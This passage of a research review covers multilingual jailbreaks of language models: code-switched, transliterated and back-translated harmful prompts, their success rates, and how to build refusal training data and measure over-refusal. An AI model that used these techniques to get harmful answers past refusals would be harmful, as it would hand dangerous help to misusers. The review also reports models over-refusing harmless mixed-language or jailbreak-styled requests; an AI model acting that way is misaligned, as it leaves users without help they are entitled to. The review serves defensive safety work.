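| Mistral 7B | 18.13% | 37.17% | 43.17% |
| Average | 14.2% | 26.0% | 30.4% |

The paper's main claim is that mixed prompts had a 46.7% higher attack success rate than English ones, but these averages show a rise of about 114%. The English average is 46.7% of the mixed one, so the claim may come from misreading that ratio as an increase.

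Most of the rise doesn't depend on mixing, though, because translating the prompts into Javanese alone brought the average to 26.0%. The absolute rates also look too high. GPT-4o's answers to the English prompts contained a refusal phrase 99.18% of the time, yet the judge called 13.65% of them harmful, so many of the answers it called harmful must have included a refusal phrase.

In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) translated 120 harmful questions word by word, picking a language at random for each word, usually from a set of four. They also told the model to answer in the same mixture. The highest rates of unsafe answers were 67.23% for GPT-3.5 and 40.34% for GPT-4o, compared with 1.67% and 0% in English alone. (Lemofouet and colleagues misattribute the 40.34% figure to GPT-4.)

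Each headline rate comes from the most successful of several dozen language combinations. The rates also depend heavily on whether the prompt asks for a mixed-language answer. In a follow-up test with three combinations, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 27% to 31% of the questions when both the question and the answer were mixed, and to 10% to 16% when only the question was mixed. English questions with a mixed answer never succeeded. A bilingual user who types a mixed question and lets the model choose how to reply is closest to the case where only the question is mixed.

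The judge was Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. It could miss harmful instructions written in a polite tone, so these rates are hard to compare with those from other studies.

### Mixing two languages

Results for two languages are more relevant to real users, and they are less alarming. When Song and colleagues mixed English and Chinese, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4.17% of the questions, compared with 3.33% in Chinese alone, a difference of one answer out of 120. Its rate was 12.50% for Dutch and French and 23.08% for Vietnamese and Thai, even when it was told to answer in the mixture. GPT-3.5 had a much higher rate for English and Chinese, at 30.00%.

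Yoo and colleagues also varied the number of languages in each prompt, using every even-sized combination of the ten, for a total of 160,965 prompts. Two-language prompts succeeded more often than single-language ones against GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and the success rate kept rising as more languages were added.

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested spoken prompts that mix languages. They translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then had GPT-4o mix each of the ten possible pairs of these five languages by replacing 40% to 60% of the words. Native speakers checked the results, and a speech generator converted them to audio. The table shows how nine audio models responded to the harmful prompts on average.

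| Spoken prompt | Refused | Off-topic answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language made almost no difference to the rate of harmful answers. When the mix didn't include English, refusals fell by nearly 12 points. Most of that drop went to off-topic answers, but harmful answers also rose by 4.5 points. Some of that rise may not come from mixing, because the single-language average includes English, usually the safest language, while the last row does not.

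The SALMoNN model gave harmful answers to 24.8% of the single-language prompts but 10.7% of the mixtures without English, an exception to the paper's claim that code-switching weakened safety in every model.

Prompts that people mix themselves may cause even fewer failures. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected image requests that people in the Global South had written in their own mixtures of languages, then translated the non-English parts into English. For 2.13% of the prompts, one safety filter flagged the English version but passed the mixed one. The filter only labelled requests, so the figure is weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer them.

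### Switching only the harmful words, or only the script

In *Minionese*, an ICML workshop paper, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared four ways of rewriting the same request. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 385 AdvBench prompts and produced every version of both in 18 languages across four resource tiers, for a total of 55,440 prompts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The last column gives examples of the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

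| Version | How the researchers made it | Where it worked best | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full translation | Google Translate | Low-resource languages | Llama: Yoruba 100%, Zulu 97% |
| Code-switching | Translated only the harmful words and left the rest in English | Similar across tiers, and strong in low-resource languages | Llama: Yoruba 82%, Zulu 85% |
| Transliteration | Translated the prompt, then changed its script | Better-resourced languages that don't use the Latin script | Llama: Korean 99%, Hindi 99% |
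| Translationese | Translated the prompt, translated it back, and translated it again | Mid-resource languages | Aya: Korean 51%, against 14% for plain translation |

The Hindi result is the most worrying. Llama failed to refuse 15% of the harmful prompts in Hindi script and 99% of those in Latin letters, which many Hindi speakers use when they type. A refusal dataset that includes Hindi only in its own script would leave out this common way of writing.

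These figures are upper limits on harm, because Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. An irrelevant reply from a model that couldn't read the Latin-letter Korean would count. Their coherence filter would not catch such a reply, since it checks an answer's language, characters and length but not whether it addresses the request.

Some of the transliteration results are also hard to believe. Qwen's rate for Yoruba was 75% with plain translation and 0% after conversion to Latin letters, although Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet. The paper reports that Qwen's Yoruba rate was 38 points below its English rate and its Russian rate was 48 points below. If the 0% Yoruba rate is 38 points below English, the English rate is 38% and the Russian rate would have to be −10%, which is impossible.

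Ifebi and colleagues suggest that transliteration keeps a model from recognizing the harm, while code-switching interferes with how the model identifies the language. They measured the models' activations only on plain translations, so these explanations are guesses. The behavioural results still suggest that a developer should test transliterated and mixed prompts separately from translated ones.

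### Generating mixed prompts for training

A developer with an English attack set and its translations has most of the material needed to write mixed-language prompts. There are two common ways to combine the English and translated text.

Word replacement uses an alignment program, which works out which word in one sentence corresponds to which word in its translation. A script then swaps some of the pairs. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, tried two versions, one that replaced only nouns, where the grammar allowed it, and one that replaced about 20% of the words at random. This invented example shows the difference:

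| Step | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | Please send the report to my teacher tomorrow. |
| Spanish | Por favor, manda el informe a mi profesora mañana. |
| English with Spanish nouns | Please send the informe to my profesora tomorrow. |
| English with random Spanish words | Please manda the report to mi teacher tomorrow. |

The other way is to give a language model both versions and have it mix them. Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the sentence with blanks where a switch could go, then fill each blank with a suitable word from the translation. GPT-4o compared 300 samples for each embedded language and rated this method above word alignment every time, but the researchers didn't check its judgements against those of bilingual readers. According to Gupta and colleagues, a prompt that defines code-switching and specifies where switches may occur works better than telling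 the model to act like a bilingual person.

Language models may refuse to rewrite harmful prompts in mixed languages, just as they may refuse to translate them. Random word replacement avoids this problem because it needs no language model. The developer could also reuse the MSafeTemp templates, keeping the template in Hindi and filling the slots in English, or the reverse, and have a model repair the grammar. Training on both versions would be sensible, because a model trained only on prompts with the harmful words in the embedded language might learn to detect harm only there.

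The choice of matrix language also affects how well a model understands the prompt. Mohamed and colleagues tested eight models on reading, knowledge and inference questions. Putting foreign nouns into English sentences lowered every model's score, for example from 0.70 to 0.66 for Llama 70B with Arabic nouns. Putting English nouns into sentences in other languages often raised scores, for example from 0.35 to 0.48 for Mistral 7B in Arabic. Models may therefore understand a mostly Arabic request with English nouns better than a purely Arabic one, which would make them better able both to answer it and to refuse it.

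### Checking whether the mixture sounds natural

Some automatic measures count how much mixing a sentence contains. One is the code-mixing index:

CMI = 100 × (1 − words in the most common language / all words)

Words that belong to no language, such as numbers, don't count. Another measure is the share of neighbouring word pairs where the language changes. The English sentence with Spanish nouns has six English words and two Spanish ones, so its index is 100 × (1 − 6/8) = 25, and the language changes at four of its seven word boundaries. The sentence with random replacements has the same scores, although few bilingual people would say it. These measures can find prompts that the generator left almost entirely in English, but they can't identify unnatural ones.

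Song and colleagues instead checked whether each mixed question preserved the original's meaning. They translated it back into English and kept it only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9. This filters out badly damaged questions but doesn't test whether the mixture is natural, and questions mixed randomly word by word passed. They also found that acceptable versions became much harder to produce as they added languages.

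Bilingual readers are the best check, and Ceccatelli and colleagues used them for every mixed prompt. A developer can't do that for hundreds of language pairs, and Mazumder and Anil (2026), in *A Two-Way Street*, conclude that no trustworthy score exists for filtering mixed text. They also report that quality depends heavily on the pair. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT wrote fluent Singlish but poor English–Tamil mixtures. Readers' time is therefore best spent checking a small sample from every pair, then more from the pairs that do badly.

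The usual translation filter, which discards any prompt in the wrong language, will also discard many mixed prompts, so the developer needs a program that identifies the language of each word.

### How many pairs to cover

With n languages, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten languages make 45 pairs, and the 44 training languages in MSafeTemp make 946. If either language in a pair can be the matrix language, these counts double to 90 and 1,892.

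Mixing each of MSafeTemp's 2,000 training seeds once for every pair of languages would produce 1,892,000 prompts, slightly more than MSafeTemp itself contains. It would also be wasteful, because few people mix pairs such as Latvian and Yoruba.

A smaller plan is to start with pairs that large communities speak, such as Hindi and English, Tagalog and English, or Arabic and French. The developer could pair English with each of the other 43 languages, then add a few dozen local pairs without English. To cover the rest thinly, the developer could assign each seed to ten random pairs, which would give 20,000 prompts, or about 21 per pair.

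An attacker can mix languages that people don't normally mix, so the test set should include some unlikely mixtures, such as those of unrelated languages. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 8% to 18% of questions that mixed languages from one family and 27% to 31% of those that mixed several families. Testing on language pairs kept out of training would also show whether refusals carry over to new mixtures.

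### Whether training on mixed prompts helps

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to refuse mixed-language prompts and measured the effect. Gupta and colleagues recommend including mixed-language attacks in safety training but cite no test of the idea. Small experiments may exist, but developers should treat the benefit as unproven.

The closest evidence concerns how well a model understands mixed-language text. Mohamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on about 14,600 examples made from TED talk transcripts. Each example gave the model an English sentence and its translation and asked it to write a version that mixed the two languages. Before this training, the model scored 0.59 on questions in English and as low as 0.48 when the same questions were mixed with another language. Training raised the mixed scores by 0.03 to 0.04, which recovered roughly a third of the loss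 from mixing in Arabic nouns.

Simply telling a model that the question mixes languages was less reliable. It raised Qwen 72B's score on English with Chinese nouns from 0.65 to 0.72 but lowered Llama 70B's from 0.67 to 0.50.

Refusals could improve more than this or less, depending on whether the model misreads mixed requests or understands them and complies anyway.

Training only on harmless mixed text may also weaken refusals. Upadhayay and Behzadan, as described by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on a new or artificial language could do this even when all the data was harmless. Mixing two languages the model already knows is a milder change, but developers who add mixed text to improve understanding should retest refusals afterwards.

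### Keeping mixture from becoming a reason to refuse

If every mixed-language prompt in the training data is harmful, a model could learn to refuse whenever it sees two languages together. Its attack success rate would be low, but it might refuse a user who asks for a recipe in a mixture of Hindi and English, even though it would answer the same request in either language alone.

Something similar has happened with other surface features. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that, after training on harmful prompts alone, refused 74–84% of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style lowered the refusal rate to 30–51%, but raised the attack success rate on a set of jailbreak prompts by three to five percentage points. The size of these effects depended on how the researchers chose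 the harmful prompts. The experiment didn't involve mixed languages, but mixing is at least as easy for a model to detect as a jailbreak's wording.

Mixed training data needs harmless prompts with the same language pairs, matrix languages, scripts and spellings as the attacks. Some can be benign versions of the attacks, but many should be ordinary questions, since most bilingual users will never write anything like an attack. Refusals should also be in the user's matrix language. Yoo and colleagues found that models tended to answer mixed prompts entirely in English, which may not suit someone who writes mostly in Swahili.

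A developer can test for the problem by asking the same harmless questions in Hindi, in English and in a mixture of the two. Suppose the model refuses 4% of the questions in Hindi, 2% in English and 15% in the mixture. The extra 11 points over Hindi come from the mixing, and the obvious remedy is to add more harmless mixed examples. Minionese has harmless counterparts in all 18 languages that could be used for this test, but Ifebi and colleagues report success rates only for the harmful prompts.

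## Assembling the training mix

A translated attack set pairs harmful prompts with refusals, and a model trained on nothing else could do well by refusing everything. Developers therefore add harmless requests that resemble the attacks, along with ordinary instructions, preferably in the same languages. They often train in two stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by direct preference optimization (DPO).

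### The two losses

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For SFT, the loss on one example is

L_SFT = −(1/T) × Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 … T

- x is the prompt.
- y_1 … y_T are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the given answer, and T is how many there are.
- π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the next token after the prompt and the answer so far.

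If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.30 to the training loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Training lowers the loss, so training on refusals makes refusals more likely, both for the training prompts and for prompts that resemble them. The formula doesn't limit how far this spreads, so the model needs examples with helpful answers to learn when not to refuse.

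Trainers usually average the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch. A helpful answer of 400 tokens then counts 20 times as much as a refusal of 20 tokens, so the number of refusals in a mix is a poor guide to their influence.

DPO needs two answers to each prompt. Its loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β × [ log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

- y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
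- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer y.
- π_ref is the same probability from a frozen copy of the model, saved before DPO began.
- β is a positive number that sets how much a change in these probabilities counts.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since DPO began. Both start at zero, which gives a loss of about 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes 148 times more likely and the rejected one 148 times less likely, the bracket equals 10 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31.

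DPO makes a model refuse more when the prompt is harmful and the preferred answer is a refusal, and refuse less when the prompt is harmless and the rejected answer is a refusal. In RefusEU the preferred answer is always a refusal, so its data could only push the model towards refusing.

The DPO loss falls even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. To keep the preferred answer likely, Neuwinger and colleagues added 0.2 times the SFT loss on that answer when they trained on MSafeTemp.

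### What went into the MSafeTemp mix

The table gives their full SFT mix. Its last column counts the pairs they later used for DPO on one model, the Swiss Apertus-8B.

| Data | Target answer | Rows | Share of SFT signal | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with generic fillers | Refusal | 91,642 | 4.2% | 1,758 |
| Localized attacks | Refusal | 39,168 | 1.8% | 354 |
| Harmful requests, unwrapped | Refusal | 20,724 | 2.5% | 1,278 |
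| Harmful requests in jailbreak prompts | Refusal | 56,258 | 2.0% | 1,698 |
| Benign twins, safe to answer fully | Full help | 120,349 | 5.5% | 8,462 |
| Benign twins, bounded | Partial help | 10,713 | 0.5% | 830 |
| Harmless requests, unwrapped | Full help | 22,413 | 4.5% | 21,166 |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak prompts | Full help | 22,446 | 2.5% | 7,817 |
| Short harmless requests | Full help | 25,103 | 3.0% | 14,909 |
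| General instructions | Full help | 1,851,189 | 73.5% | 0 |
| Total | | 2,260,005 | 100% | 58,272 |

("Unwrapped" presumably means without the role play or other framing that nearly all the WildGuardMix seeds have.)

Refusals make up 10.5% of the training signal, harmless requests 16% and general instructions 73.5%. The mix has similar numbers of refusals (207,792 rows) and harmless requests (201,024 rows), but the researchers gave the harmless requests about 1.5 times as much weight.

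The mix also leaves out most of the available attacks. The training part of MSafeTemp contains roughly 1.2 million harmful variants with generic fillers, and the mix uses about 7% of them, or roughly one for each seed and language. By the same estimate, it uses about 80% of the benign twins that are safe to answer fully. A developer who copies this recipe will probably run short of harmless prompts long before running short of attacks.

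The training mix includes short harmless requests because, without them, nearly every one-sentence task in the safety data, such as a request to write or explain something, would be answered with a refusal, and the model could learn to refuse short tasks. Gemma rewrote short harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same form, keeping sensitive words where they sounded natural. The researchers translated some of these into the training languages. They dropped any that closely matched a prompt in HarmBench or OR-Bench because they planned to test on both.

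The general instructions come from Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public collection. The researchers removed every answer that opened with a refusal and every row derived from WildGuardMix, the source of their seeds. The general instructions keep the model useful. The base version of Apertus-8B scored 46.8 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, when trained on the safety data alone, and 67.8 when trained on the full mix.

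The general instructions should cover the same languages as the attacks. Suppose the safety rows in this mix were spread evenly over the 44 languages and all the general instructions were in English. About half of the Yoruba prompts would then be paired with refusals, compared with about one in 400 of the English prompts. A model could easily learn from this to refuse prompts because they are in Yoruba.

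In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) avoided this kind of imbalance in a small training experiment by dividing 60,000 instructions equally among six languages. They took as many as they could from a collection written by native speakers and filled the gaps in lower-resource languages with templated and translated examples.

### Making benign twins

After Gemma has filled MSafeTemp's templates with harmless words to make benign twins, a judge model sorts the results into requests that are safe to answer fully, requests that need a bounded answer, requests that are still harmful and requests that make no sense. An invented template shows the difference:

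| Version | Prompt | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Write a phone script that gets `target` to `harmful_action`. | A refusal |
| Safe to answer fully | Write a phone script that gets pensioners to book a free eye test. | The whole script |
| Bounded | Write a phone script that gets bank trainees to practise spotting a fake police call. | The warning signs and how to respond, but no script that a fraudster could read out |

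A bounded request has a legitimate purpose, but a complete answer would also help a criminal. Refusing such a request is not clearly a mistake, so Neuwinger and colleagues measured over-refusal only on requests that are safe to answer fully. They kept the bounded requests for training and paired them with answers that help while leaving out the dangerous details.

Only 52% of the candidate twins from WildGuardMix and 61% of those from HarmBench passed the judge. About three quarters of the rejected HarmBench candidates were still harmful, probably because the fixed part of some templates is harmful with any filler.

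About 10% of the accepted twins from WildGuardMix are bounded. The true share may be higher, because fluent speakers disputed some of the "benign" labels, and some of those requests would probably fit better in the bounded group.

### Why most attacks gave no preference pair

For the DPO stage, Neuwinger and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own answers. They sampled three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one. They also got one forced refusal per prompt by instructing the model to refuse. GPT-OSS-120B labelled all the answers.

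A harmful prompt produced a preference pair only if the model had both refused it and answered it harmfully at least once. After SFT the model refused most harmful prompts every time, so those prompts had no harmful answer to use as the rejected response. The researchers chose not to use harmful answers from another model.

If a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability p and otherwise refuses, the chance that three independent samples include both kinds of answer is

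1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

When three responses are sampled per prompt, they yield a training pair only if at least one is harmful and at least one is harmless. The chance of this is about 6% for a prompt that the model answers harmfully 2% of the time, and 75% for one that it answers harmfully half the time. The pairs therefore come mostly from prompts that the model answers inconsistently, which is probably where they are most useful.

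The formula also gives zero when p is 1, so a prompt that the model always answers harmfully produces no pair, although this is the worst kind of failure. A forced refusal could have served as the preferred answer in those cases, but the researchers used forced refusals only with harmless prompts. If a model still reliably complies with harmful prompts in some language after SFT, its developer should probably add pairs that use forced refusals this way, or return to SFT with more refusals in that language.

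Harmless prompts produced pairs much more easily, because a forced refusal could be used whenever the model had not refused on its own. Of the 58,272 pairs, 53,184 (91%) came from harmless prompts and 5,088 from harmful ones, so this stage mainly taught the model when to help. The harmful pairs equal 2.4% of the harmful rows in the SFT mix, but the share of prompts that produced a pair could be higher. The fully answerable benign twins produced pairs for only 7% of their rows, which suggests that the researchers sampled answers for only part of the data.

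A DPO set of mostly harmless prompts suits a model that already refuses well, but it would contain few examples to correct a model that still answers many attacks.

### The language of the reply

Attack success rates don't show whether a model replies in the right language, because a refusal in the wrong language still withholds the harmful help. Krasnodębska and colleagues separately measured the share of replies in the language of the question. Every version of Llama 70B they tested scored close to 100%. The abliterated 8B model was already unreliable before they trained it, scoring from 73.79% in Slovak to 91.07% in Polish.

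Training that model on English pairs alone cut the share by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The Slovak share fell to about 35% if that means percentage points, or about 45% if it means a relative drop. The English pairs probably taught the model to reply in English as well as to refuse, since every preferred answer was an English refusal.

Adding the other languages did not fully solve this. The share also dropped in the 8B runs that used all 12 languages or all except English. Training on a single language often improved replies in that language, but less reliably for low-resource languages.

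GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the released models in the same study, almost always refused in English with the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The language of the refusal hardly matters to someone trying to misuse the model, but it matters more to a person whose harmless request was refused by mistake, because someone who can't read the reply doesn't know to rephrase the question. GPT-OSS-20B often makes this mistake, and it refused more of MSafeTemp's benign twins than any other model in the panel. A person who asks about suicide needs a reply in their own language, ideally with a source of help in their own country.

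Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that forcing a smaller model such as Llama 8B to reply in the right language can make it less safe. One possible reason is that the model refuses more reliably when it switches to English. A developer should therefore check the reply language and the attack success rate together, on harmless prompts as well as attacks, and measure both again after trying to fix either one.

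### When the model learns a new language

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) tested whether learning a new language weakens refusals. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on harmless instructions translated into Newari, a language of Nepal with very little training text. The model then gave unsafe answers to 32 of 100 harmful requests in English and 44 of 100 in Newari.

Their table has no results for the model before this training, so it doesn't show how much the training changed the model. Atil and colleagues measured 6.0% in English and 54.0% in Bengali for the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, using different requests. Compared with those rates, 32% in English looks like damage from the training, but 44% in Newari could be an ordinary gap in refusals between languages.

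Upadhayay and Behzadan also looked at which language each layer of the model favoured as it generated text. In the last layers, English words had higher probabilities when the answer was safe than when it was unsafe. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that small models refuse more reliably when they rely on English.

A developer who teaches a model a new language should include refusals and benign twins in that language in the same training run, then retest refusals in English. Yoon and colleagues trained on their multilingual instructions and safety data together so that the model would learn both to follow instructions and to refuse.

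### Who pays for the refusals

Safety training can make a model's answers to harmless requests less useful even when the model doesn't refuse. Yoon and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing four open models with their abliterated versions. They took 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from each of three over-refusal tests (XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard) and used GPT-4o to translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5 mini then judged which version's answer to each prompt was more helpful.

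They define the safety cost in a language L as the abliterated model's win rate, and compare it with English:

extra cost(L) = cost(L) − cost(English)

A positive figure means that safety training did more harm, or less good, to answers in L than to answers in English. The table shows the average of this figure over the five languages, in percentage points. The last column uses only pairs of answers with similar lengths, since a judge may favour longer ones.

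| Model | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

With two of the four models, people who write in other languages pay more than people who write in English. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this pattern is consistent, but Llama shows almost no difference, and English users pay more with Qwen3. They attribute Qwen3's lower cost in other languages to its safety training failing to take effect there, which also leaves those users less protected.

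"Cost" is also a misleading word for some of these results, because the safety-trained models gave better answers on average in all four languages checked. In that check, which covered three of the models, the judge's win rate for the safety-trained version was 68% in English, 64% in Chinese, 59% in Thai and 56% in Korean, so the advantage was smaller outside English. Some of that advantage may come from damage done by abliteration. If the damage were greater in some languages than in others, it would distort the comparison, although the researchers found little sign of this on ordinary tasks.

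On OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts lie closest to the boundary, most of the drop in scores came from refusals. On the other two tests the refusal rates barely differed, and the judge mostly marked answers down for giving fewer usable steps or covering less of the question, which an over-refusal rate would not measure. The judge seems sound, since it agreed with native speakers about as well in Korean and Chinese as in English (kappa between 0.63 and 0.66).

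The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B that differed only in a quarter of their data. For that quarter, one copy received 20,000 English safety examples and the other received 20,000 additional ordinary instructions in several languages. The copy without safety data won 57.9% of the comparisons in English but only 41.6% on average in the other languages. As with the released Qwen3, safety data hurt answers less in other languages than in English, so the experiment doesn't confirm the finding for Gemma and Qwen2.5. It suggests that English safety data affects English answers most. If so, translating refusals into Korean would probably shift some of the loss in quality to Korean users, unless the developer also adds helpful answers in Korean.

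### Over-refusal tests beyond English

The best-known tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, are in English. Neuwinger and colleagues describe two multilingual tests from 2025, LinguaSafe and MORBench. LinguaSafe measures oversensitivity in several languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues used its harm types to label MSafeTemp. MORBench selects harmless prompts close to the safety boundary but leaves out low-resource languages, where developers are most likely to need translated attacks.

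Neither test pairs each harmless prompt with a harmful one from the same template. If a model refuses many harmless Thai prompts and few harmful ones, the tester can't tell whether the model judges harm badly in Thai or the two sets differ in topic and wording. MSafeTemp's twins allow that comparison in 60 languages, but they share the faults of the process that made the training data. A developer who trains on twins should also test on harmless prompts from another source, ideally written by native speakers.

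Translating an English test takes the least work of the alternatives, but the translated test may be too easy. A quarter of the XSTest prompts that Yoon and colleagues sampled depend on words with two meanings, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Many languages would use a verb closer to "end" or "stop", so the translated prompt would contain nothing to trigger a refusal. A low over-refusal rate on the translation would therefore be weak evidence of how the model handles sensitive words in that language.

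Prompts labeled harmless need checking too. Neuwinger and colleagues used a judge model to review OR-Bench and found that about 20% of its prompts were harmful enough to refuse. Their judge is stricter than others, so the true share may be lower. But if it is close to 20%, a careful model could never reach zero refusals on the test, and some of the refusals that Yoon and colleagues counted as over-refusal would be correct.

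## What training on translated attacks achieved

Four published experiments fine-tuned a model on safety data translated into several languages, and all four report fewer harmful answers afterwards. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the translations, because more safety training in English might have done the same. Testing this requires training a second copy of the model on the same amount of English-only data. Two of the experiments included an English-only copy, but in both the multilingual copy apparently got more training, a problem RefusEU also had.

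### Self-Defence

Deng and colleagues called their 2023 remedy Self-Defence because the model produces nearly all of its own training data:

1. People write a few English examples. Some pair an unsafe request with a refusal, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer.
2. The model writes more examples like these.
3. The model translates all of them into each target language.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the English and translated examples together.

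Researchers had ChatGPT translate 50 English prompt-response pairs, 30% of them unsafe, into the nine other languages of MultiJail. They then fine-tuned it on all 500 pairs, of which only 150 were attacks. The average unsafe rate on MultiJail in those nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. With an English jailbreak prompt added to each request, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 80.92% to 60.00%.

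They also varied the share of unsafe pairs and tested each version on 30 MultiJail prompts per language. They measured usefulness with XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and X-CSQA, a set of common-sense questions.

| Unsafe pairs in training | Safe answers, plain requests | Safe answers, with jailbreak prompt | XNLI accuracy | X-CSQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.33% | 37.00% | 40.00% | 53.33% |
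| 30% | 93.00% | 34.00% | 40.00% | 42.78% |
| 70% | 95.33% | 69.00% | 31.67% | 50.00% |
| 100% | 97.67% | 83.67% | 23.33% | 47.22% |

On plain requests, the version trained on the 30% mix gave safe answers nearly 11 points more often than the version with no unsafe pairs, but with the jailbreak prompt it did no better. Before any fine-tuning, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 80.92% of the jailbreak prompts, so even ordinary examples seem to have weakened the jailbreak. The translated attacks therefore probably contributed little to the fall in that rate to 60.00%. Higher shares of unsafe pairs clearly helped against the jailbreak.

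The model became less useful as the share of unsafe training pairs rose. The version trained only on unsafe pairs scored below 33% on XNLI, worse than guessing among the three possible answers. Each accuracy figure comes from 180 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Deng and colleagues suspected that their refusals were too curt and suggested explaining in more detail why a request is unsafe. They did not test whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

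Self-Defence had no comparison model trained only on English examples, and every language in the test was also in the training data. The result is good evidence that a few hundred examples can change a model that already refuses well in English, but not that the examples had to be in ten languages.

### Training Llama 2 on translated preferences

Shen and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no refusal training. For training data, they used the small 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB to translate HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two answers, from English into nine languages. They then tested the trained models on translated AdvBench requests. The table gives harmful rates, which leave out irrelevant answers. Some averages are calculated from the published figures for single languages.

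| Training | English | Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French | Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| SFT, English only | 43% | 71.3% | 79.6% |
| SFT, Kamba only | 79% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| SFT, all ten languages | 52% | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, all ten languages | 63% | 66.8% | 78.0% |
| Llama 2-chat (Meta's own training) | 30% | 37.0% | 57.0% |

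Averaged over the five high-resource languages, SFT on the translated data cut the harmful rate from 77.4% to 57.4%. In the low-resource languages, the rate fell only from 80.4% to 70.6%. (The paper gives the high-resource drop as 23.0 points, not 20.0, because it subtracted 57.4% from the low-resource starting rate.) Shen and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning could do little for low-resource languages because the model had seen too little of them in pretraining.

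Compared with the English-only copy, the translations seem to have helped more than that conclusion suggests. Training on English alone halved the harmful rate in English but barely changed it in other languages. Adding the translations lowered the rate by a further 12.5 points in the other high-resource languages and by 9 points in the low-resource ones. The ten-language copy presumably trained on about ten times as much data, so some of this improvement may come from the extra data.

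But the harmful rate also makes the result look better than it was, because the trained model still gave irrelevant answers to most requests in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo. Its following rate in these languages rose only from 24.8% to 28.2%. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average following rate gives an attack success rate of about 20% both before and after training.

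Reinforcement learning did worse than SFT, probably because of the reward model. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance, so its rewards can't teach a model to refuse in a language like Igbo.

To test their explanation, the researchers repeated the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups of languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. If a lack of low-resource text were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the low-resource group. ALMA's extra pretraining may have been too limited to show this effect.

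The fine-tuning method affected general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to general English questions from 1 to 10, the base model scored 4.78. Training all the parameters lowered this to 4.34, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, raised it to 5.00. The two methods reduced the harmful rate about equally.

### MULBERE and its English-only control

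Ordinary refusal training covers only the attacks in the data. *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a more aggressive method called targeted latent adversarial training. While the model reads a harmful request, the method searches for a change to the model's internal activations that makes a harmful answer more likely. It then trains the model to refuse despite that change.

The researchers applied this refusal training to Llama 2-chat 7B in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, one language after another, using Google Translate to translate the attacks. After each language, they trained the model on ordinary chat examples to keep it useful. They made two multilingual versions, one with chat examples in the same language as the attacks and one with only English chat examples. They also trained a control the same way, using only English.

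The table gives attack success rates on translated HarmBench requests. Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese were held out of training.

| Language | Original model | English-only training | Multilingual, translated chat | Multilingual, English chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Spanish | 4.5% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Korean | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Arabic | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
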